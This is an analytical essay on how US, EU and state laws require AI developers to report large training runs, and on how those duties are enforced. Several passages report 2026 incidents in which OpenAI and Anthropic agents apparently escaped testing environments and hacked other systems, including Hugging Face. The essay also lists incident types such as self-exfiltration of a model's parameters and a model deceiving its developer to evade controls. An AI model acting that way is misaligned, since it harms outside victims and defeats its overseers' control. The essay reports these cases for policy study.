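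No company is publicly known to have refused to answer, and there is no public sign that Commerce threatened anyone with prosecution. Fear of the penalty may have contributed, but the companies had other reasons to answer. They were large and easy to find, and some probably needed the bureau's permission to export chips or other technology. Kendler told the senators that survey answers informed the bureau's use of export controls. A company that refused risked annoying officials whose goodwill it needed, much as a drug company would by antagonizing the FDA.

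### The proposed rule of September 2024

In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the duty permanent. Every quarter, a developer would have to email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months. Owners of large clusters would have to do the same, and the bureau would send a separate survey about biological models. After each notice, the bureau would ask about training, ownership, security and tests.

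| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned runs or clusters | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to the bureau's questions | 30 days |
| Correction of an incomplete filing | 14 days |
| Answers to requests for clarification | 7 days, with extensions on request |
| Confirmation that the company has nothing more to report | Each of the next seven quarters |

Under this schedule, the bureau would usually have had advance notice of a run, but not always. A developer that planned a run for September would report it in April and again in July, but one that decided in late April to start in May would first report the run on 15 July, when it might be two months old. The rule also counted fine-tuning as training, so some runs that would fall below the threshold under Heim and Koessler's narrower count would have exceeded it.

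The seven quarterly confirmations were a low-effort way to make a developer's silence more informative. A developer that sends nothing can later claim it misunderstood the threshold, but knowingly sending a false denial to a federal agency is a separate crime with a maximum of five years in prison. However, only companies that had already filed a notice would have had to send the confirmations, so a developer that had never reported anything could stay silent without lying.

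CCIA (2024), an association of computer and internet companies, supported the bureau's aims but asked for a lighter schedule, with reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It also asked that companies with no new developments only have to confirm that their work was continuing. These changes would have made filing easier, but with annual reports, a developer could plan a run, finish it and release the model before the next report was due. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to using compute thresholds at all.

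Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) proposed in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the bureau collect more information, through a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips. Either would have made officials more likely to learn of an unreported run.

The bureau recognised that the answers would be "extremely sensitive", promised the confidentiality that section 705 provides, and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. It did not ask about penalties, and its draft contained no new ones, so the maximum fine would have stayed at $10,000. It hinted at a possible benefit for the industry. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that the government might use the reports to decide which kinds of model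 to fund. But the draft did not promise money to companies that filed, so a developer could not count on funding.

The rule was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. The revocation did not change section 705 of the Defense Production Act, so a later president could send a new survey. Lawfare reports that Congress last extended the Act through September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to revise it. The wording of section 705 lets the president demand reports for two years after the Act lapses, although the Act's general termination clause also applies to that section.

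### Voluntary testing and new forms of pressure

The federal government then relied mainly on agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine their models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held since 2024. The article describes these five companies as all the major American frontier laboratories, but this leaves out Meta, which also trains very large models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

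A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before public release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that an earlier outline had suggested 90 days, and that the order expressly prohibits requiring a licence or prior clearance.

Developers gain more from testing than from notification, because government experts may find a dangerous weakness before the public does. But testing gives officials access to a finished model shortly before release, so they don't learn from it what training a developer is planning, which was the first item developers had to report under section 4.2.

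The government has meanwhile used compulsory powers against AI companies for other purposes. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress objected that Commerce had required a licence before certain AI models could go to foreign persons anywhere in the world, which they thought could substantially restrict the models' use even inside the United States. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision in July 2026, saying that it was based on an evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments, S&P Global reported. Whether or not voluntary testing contributed to this decision, a developer could conclude that showing CAISI a dangerous model might lead to restrictions on that model. The developer would then have a reason to share less about the models that officials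 most need to examine.

Defence officials also threatened in 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to get the military unrestricted use of the company's technology, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Nobody is known to have made a comparable threat to obtain a report of a training run.

### State laws and the White House accord

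While the federal government had no reporting duty of its own, it tried to limit the states' power to create one. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed another executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

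An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. The disclosure laws of New York, California and Illinois remain in force unless Congress, a court or a valid federal rule displaces them. A national standard might require as much of developers as those laws do, or it might replace them with weaker requirements.

In August 2026, U.S. senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a durable public framework for evaluating frontier models. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they noted that Executive Order 14409 had left many implementation questions open and argued that a rigorous and predictable process would need a statute.

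The next federal step was another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor could check how much computation a developer had used, but the government would learn the total only if the auditor could pass it on.

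### What developers publish about training compute

Some developers have published the size of a training run when the figure helped them. Meta released the parameters of its Llama 3.1 models for others to build on, and disclosed in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the largest had taken 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Readers could check this, because a common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and then by six. Meta had used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and

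6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used 2.788 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price. Publishing this low figure advertised the company's efficiency. The same estimation method, applied to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither run would have crossed the 10^26 threshold.

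OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety. Unlike Grossman's buyer, customers had little reason to assume the worst, because they could judge the model by using it and cared much less about how much computation went into training it.

Anthropic gave a more limited answer about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. After Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, wrote about the model in *A new generation of AIs* (2025), Anthropic told him that it did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. The company volunteered this but did not disclose the total training compute, and outsiders could not check the claim. A developer whose model had crossed the threshold would have had less reason to correct him.

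## The European Union's notification duty for large models

The European Union put its reporting duty in a statute, the AI Act, so no single official can revoke it as President Trump revoked the American order. Since 2 August 2025, a company that trains a large general-purpose model for the European market has had to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that fail to notify it. The maximum fine rises with a company's worldwide sales.

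### The procedure in Articles 51 and 52

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task. Article 51 creates a category for those with "systemic risk", meaning models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Officials cannot test a model before it exists, so a model is presumed to belong in the category once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

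The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks. *Article 52*, as published online by the European Commission, counts the two weeks from the day the model crosses the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its total computing before the main pre-training run begins, and the two weeks start if the estimate is above the threshold. A developer that makes such an estimate on 1 March has to notify by 15 March, so if the run begins on 5 March, the Commission may first hear of it ten days into the run. Under the American draft rule, the notice could have come two months into a run. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep track of its computing and notify the Commission if it later finds that the model will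 cross.

A developer that disagrees with the presumption can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission strongly advises it to add technical details such as the number of parameters. Safety measures do not count, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The developer's extra duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

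This procedure gives some developers a reason to file. The best models keep improving, and the Commission does not treat high-impact capability as a fixed level, so a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP that trails far behind the leaders has some chance of an exemption, but its developer must notify the Commission to request one. Officials can then assume the worst about any benchmark score the developer leaves out, as buyers do with Milgrom's salesman. A developer at the frontier cannot argue that its model trails the leaders, so the procedure adds nothing to its private benefit from filing.

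The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The extra duties then begin when the Commission informs the developer, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. A developer that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission is in a worse position, because its duties date back to the crossing. If it crosses in January and the Commission finds out in October, it may have gone nine months without the required risk assessments and incident reports, in addition to failing to notify.

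Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Such a list could serve some of the same purpose as the public register of clinical trials, because a rival or researcher could see that a powerful model on sale in Europe was missing from it. As of December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published a list, and no developer's notification seems to have become public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models developers have reported, although the first notices, for models in training or planned when the duty began, were due by mid-August 2025.

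Some well-known models may not require notification yet. Meta's own figure puts Llama 3.1 well over the threshold, but developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Estimating the computation in advance

A developer may choose its own method of estimating, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines describe two. One is the estimate from parameters and training tokens that reproduces Meta's figure for Llama 3.1. The other starts from the hardware:

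C = N × L × H × U.

Here C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the run's length in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer plans to run 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds, at 40 percent of their peak speed. The Commission uses 989 trillion operations a second as the H100's peak, so the estimate is

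4,000 × (5.184 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is below the threshold. But the developer also plans to generate private artificial training data with another model, which will take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and to keep only the best tenth. Under the guidelines, it has to count the computation for the discarded data too, because it needs all the data to select the best. The total is about 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify. If it counted only the computation for the data it keeps, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and it would conclude that it didn't have to notify.

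The 30 percent margin creates doubt only near the threshold. A reported total of 1.1 × 10^25 could mean a true total of about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^25. But a run of 10^26 is ten times the threshold, so a developer planning one could not attribute a failure to notify to estimation error.

The exclusions matter more for frontier developers. They may leave out of their totals the computation spent on safety tests, on failed experiments, and on training a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one (distillation). A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a parent model, keep it in-house, and sell a distilled model whose own total is below the threshold. It might argue that the parent needs no notice either, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission could still designate the distilled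 model based on its capabilities, but only after the training was over.

### What a notice costs the developer

The notice is short. A developer has to state the estimated total compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the number. The American survey also covered security, ownership and test results.

The expensive duties are those in Article 55, which requires risk assessment, security and incident reporting for every model with systemic risk. The European Commission counts as serious incidents the theft of a model's parameters, a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems, and cyberattacks. It considers a model's life to begin with the main pre-training run and treats the developer's later versions as the same model, so the risk work continues from training until the model is no longer used.

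A developer that stays silent avoids the burden of these duties only until officials learn about the model. They will probably learn about a flagship product soon, because anyone in the Commission can see it on sale and ask how much computation went into it. A developer is more likely to be tempted to notify late than to stay silent permanently. It could say nothing during training, notify the Commission when it releases the model, and claim that it had only just finished counting the computation. Its planning records and chip contracts might disprove that claim, but the Commission would have to demand them.

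The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, which reduces one of the drawbacks of notification for developers. Rivals could still learn from the published list that a new model exists, unless officials wait until the model is released to list it.

### The code of practice as an inducement

The EU offers developers easier treatment if they sign its code of practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties on documentation, copyright and safety. The European Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code, and said it may count commitments carried out under the code in their favour when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's point by point. The Commission warned that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

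The code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so a signatory still has to send the notice required by Article 52. Signing makes filing less burdensome because the developer knows more precisely what it will have to do afterwards, but it brings no separate reward for filing.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign.

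Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both called the code unworkable. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) also describes an open letter in which more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act by two years, complaining that the rules were unclear and that the code went beyond the law. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." Google and Mistral signed the code anyway. Meta did not sign and accepted the prospect of closer supervision, perhaps because it thought the code's commitments would be more burdensome than the extra questions.

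Some evidence suggests that officials went easier on developers that cooperated. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some developers out of its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that it had already been in close dialogue with them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes another set of requests, sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. A company could have avoided this second request by publishing its summary, so the Commission rewarded compliance as much as informal cooperation.

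Cooperation has not protected developers when something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. In the summer of 2026, both found that their AI agents, which can carry out computer tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. They have since become the first developers in line for formal proceedings. This probably doesn't show that disclosure backfired, because the break-ins were serious and the outside victims could have reported them anyway. But a developer with a problem that no outsider could discover might still conclude that disclosing it would backfire.

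### Fines and orders

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This standard is easier to meet than the willful violation that American officials had to prove before punishing a company for not naming its owners, because a developer can also be liable for carelessly counting its computation.

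The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If notifying and the duties that follow would cost it €30 million and bring no benefit, and if it expected any fine to be the maximum, notifying would be less expensive whenever it thought the chance of a fine was above 5 percent. A flat fine large enough to have the same effect on this developer would ruin a small company.

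Turnover is a poor measure of some AI companies, however. A new developer may have billions of euros from investors and hardly any sales. Its maximum fine is €15 million, so if filing would cost it €30 million, even a certain fine would not make filing worthwhile. For a company like Google, turnover overstates the size of the AI business, because most of it comes from advertising and other businesses that have little to do with the model in question.

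The Commission's other powers fill part of this gap. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, as well as impose fines. It can also order a developer to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. A start-up with small sales today could lose all its future sales in Europe through such an order, which would worry its investors more than a €15 million fine.

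The Commission's most direct power over unreported runs is to demand information. It can question a known developer and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer that had hoped to stay silent must admit the run or risk a second penalty. As with the American survey, this works only on companies that officials think to question. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, had 40 people working on AI safety. That should be enough to follow the handful of frontier developers, though the same staff must evaluate models as well as look for missing notices.

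### Enforcement up to December 2026

The notification duty applied for a year before the Commission could punish developers for ignoring it. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it called technical compliance dialogues with them. Regnier's remark about grace periods was correct about the duties, but the Commission could not fine developers until the year was over.

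The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. The requests covered model security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel, which could raise the chance of detecting a hidden run, since a developer's employees are the people most likely to know of one.

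Attention then shifted to the break-ins. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. He pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that it was building its own secure test environments to avoid relying on what developers told it. In October, after Virkkunen convened the scientific panel, the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

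In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. None of its publicly known steps concerned a developer's failure to notify it of a training run, so the maximum fine for that offence remains untested.

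### The risks of large fines

A developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main objection at the time was to how privacy law applied to training on Europeans' data, and the notification duty had not yet taken effect. The case shows that a large developer will withhold a model from the EU for legal reasons, but not that fines for failing to notify would make it do so.

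Developers would probably rarely give up EU sales to avoid these fines. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in turnover makes €4 billion of its sales in the EU and keeps a quarter of that, €1 billion, as profit. The maximum fine of €600 million would take more than half of a year's European profit. But if the developer thinks it has a 5 percent chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty is €30 million, far less than the €1 billion it would lose by leaving. It can also avoid the fine for a missing notice by sending the notice. The duties that follow notification are more likely to delay a release, because a developer may hold a model back until it has finished the risk assessment. Legislators may have wanted such a delay.

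Overcautious filing looks like a smaller problem. A developer close to the threshold has good reason to notify when in doubt, since carelessness can lead to a fine and its other duties would apply from the date it crossed the threshold. Grossman warned that fear of liability makes sellers overwhelm readers with irrelevant facts, but a notice that contains one number and a description of the method is too short to do that. A less welcome possibility is that a developer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP cuts its training short to stay below the threshold. Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of this because notices are confidential.

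Large fines also make litigation worthwhile, and the break-ins have already produced a dispute. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing but apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued more broadly that the incidents might amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

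The outcome could affect notification too. The official's assurance about testing is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which may require a developer to notify before training has finished. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has the better case on the notice itself, because Article 52 starts the deadline when it becomes known that a model will cross the threshold. But a developer could argue that it had not yet decided to sell the model in Europe, so it had nothing to report.

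Most frontier developers are American, so the largest fines would fall on American companies and would take a share of their worldwide revenue. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and his administration's criticism grew after the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Bloomberg reported that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension. The United States does not seem to have retaliated specifically over the AI Act so far.

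The threat of retaliation could be enough to weaken the fines, because tariffs would hurt European exporters who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would press the Commission to hold back. Lord Sumner expected magistrates to reduce a penalty that officials seldom enforced. Here officials may be reluctant to impose the penalty because it is so large, so doubling the maximum might add little to the expected penalty. The Google fine is evidence that the Commission will sometimes act despite political pressure. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", and in September its spokesman said it would enforce the AI Act in full.

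## New York's register of frontier AI developers and the laws of California and Illinois

The European Union's maximum fine rises with a company's sales, while American states have set flat amounts that would barely affect a large AI developer's finances. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to register with the state. The register lists firms, which do not have to tell New York when they begin a training run.

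### Who must register

The New York legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved it on the condition that it be amended to more closely match SB 53, a California law on the same subject. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The December text had allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Mondaq. The final text lowers those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

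The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company comes under the Act when it begins a run it intends to take past that threshold. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other later training, which Heim and Koessler would leave out. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must register.

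A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not have to register, even if it trained the most powerful model in the world. It would still have to publish a short report when it released a frontier model and tell the state about the most serious safety incidents. But the Act's penalties apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face no specific penalty for ignoring either duty.

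The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. National Law Review points out that a company's headquarters can be elsewhere. A developer that sells access to its model nationwide would struggle to claim it has no connection with the state. One that trains a model in another state and uses it only there has a better argument, and officials have few ways to learn about such a model unless the developer discloses it.

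### What a registered firm discloses and pays

The duty to register appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which must contain:

- its name and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
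- its main owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is listed on a stock exchange, the developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. These requirements resemble those the Corporate Transparency Act placed on small businesses, but New York's apply to a handful of very large companies with legal departments.

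The Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises New York's banks and insurers, will also divide the cost of administering the Act among registered developers. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget set aside $10.4 million for IT systems and staff. If DFS recovered that sum in equal shares from five developers, each would pay about $2.1 million. This is a rough estimate, because the statute does not specify how DFS should calculate the shares and the yearly cost may differ from the initial budget. Still, for most registrants the charge will probably exceed the cost of filling in the form.

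The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within DFS, runs the register. WRFA, a New York radio station, reported in September 2026 that DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers then had about seven weeks to register.

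DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Under Emmott's 1900 bill in Britain, a supplier who did not find William Jones in the register could not have told whether Jones was exempt or dishonest. Absences from New York's list will be easier to interpret, because anyone who follows the industry can name most of the companies that ought to be on it. A missing company might still claim that its revenue was too low or that it had never trained a model above the threshold.

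### When a training run becomes visible

A company that registers in January 2027 and starts a new frontier run in March has nothing to add to its statement, because the statement contains no information about models. New York learns about the run later, through the company's other duties under the Act.

| Stage | What a large developer must send or publish | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Nothing about the run | Nobody outside the company |
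| The company uses the model internally | Quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use | DIGIT, in confidence |
| A critical safety incident occurs | Report within 72 hours | DIGIT, in confidence |
| The company releases the model | Transparency report | The public |

The quarterly summaries are the closest thing to a notice. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, exempts them from New York's freedom of information law and requires DIGIT to limit access to authorised staff. National Law Review reports that DFS wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If a developer finishes a run on 10 January 2027 and its engineers start using the model the next day, the first summary is due on 30 April, more than three months later. A developer can agree a different schedule with DIGIT. The developer should have told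 the European Commission about the same run within two weeks of estimating that it would cross the threshold.

The summary covers risk, and a developer could describe the risks of its internal models without disclosing how much computation it used to train them. The transparency report does not have to state the amount either. It gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers also include the results of their risk assessments. But a developer that publishes the report because the law requires it concedes that the model's training exceeded 10^26 operations. The public therefore learns more than OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, though only once the model is on the market.

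An incident report could reveal a model earlier, but the Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over the model are the first two kinds, and they count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so had the Act been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if it met the fourth definition.

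The Act lets DIGIT adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring notice of each frontier run might fall within that power, though a developer could argue that the legislature would have mentioned something so important. Even without such a rule, DIGIT could use the register to see which developers to question.

### The penalty for staying off the register

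The Act has two sets of penalties. If a developer fails to register or gives false information, DIGIT may, after a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, and may also collect the charges the developer should have paid. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) separately lets the attorney general sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to a developer that makes certain false statements, fails to report an incident, does not follow its own safety framework, or fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document".

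It is unclear whether the last phrase covers a missing disclosure statement. A statement that a company must file is arguably a document it must transmit, and the daily penalty applies in addition to any other penalty under the Act. But the legislature gave registration its own sanction, and National Law Review treats the two provisions as distinct. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would enforce the duty to register.

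The difference matters because the daily penalty alone adds little to what a developer would owe anyway. Suppose a developer's share of the costs is $2.1 million a year. If the developer stays off the register for a year and DIGIT finds it, it owes that $2.1 million plus $365,000 in penalties. If we ignore the paperwork, a company that cared only about money would register if it thought DIGIT had more than about an 85 percent chance of catching it. If the attorney general could add $1 million, the company would register if it thought that chance was above about 60 percent.

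Most large developers can expect to be well above either figure. OpenAI could not expect to sell ChatGPT in New York without DIGIT noticing. The charges also give registered developers a reason to report rivals that have not registered. If five companies share $10.4 million equally, each pays $2.08 million. If only four of them register, each pays $2.6 million, so each could save $520,000 a year by telling DIGIT about the fifth. British merchants also wanted other firms on the register, but their own fees did not depend on whether those firms registered.

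On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act. Its other work includes privacy, online safety and technical help for other investigators in her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers at the end of November. James had already opened a confidential portal for employees of AI companies, which is likely to bring in more complaints, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Her office is unlikely to need employees' help to find an unregistered company, but employees could reveal a false risk summary or a broken safety promise.

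### California and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in California in January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Developers in California also send quarterly summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California has no register of developers and allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as Mondaq reports, and does not rise for repeat offenders.

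Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar disclosure requirements but also requires independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers. Officials in California and New York have to judge from outside whether a developer follows its safety framework, while an auditor with access to internal records can check. The auditor might also find an unannounced training run, but would have little reason to report it to the state unless the law required the developer to disclose it.

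Nobody is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to instructions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

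The group could make its accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and its assessment of the model. It could not have made one about a model that nobody outside OpenAI knew about. The dispute also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own promises.

California's biggest case against an AI developer relies on older law. On 16 November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he accused the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a claim governments have long used to stop conduct that endangers the public. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes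 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million, which may be one reason Bonta used the older laws. Another may be that SB 53 defines an incident in much the same narrow way as New York's law. The suit also illustrates how little a state can learn from a company that resists its questions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested that allegation. If it is true, OpenAI judged a thin answer safer than a full one, even though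 it knew the state was investigating.

### What $3 million means to a frontier developer

New York's maximum penalty of $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The leading developers are much larger. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's sales were running at almost $70 billion a year. That figure is unaudited and extrapolated from recent sales. If it is right, $3 million is about 0.004 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue, or about 23 minutes of sales. At that level of sales, the EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover would allow a fine of $2.1 billion.

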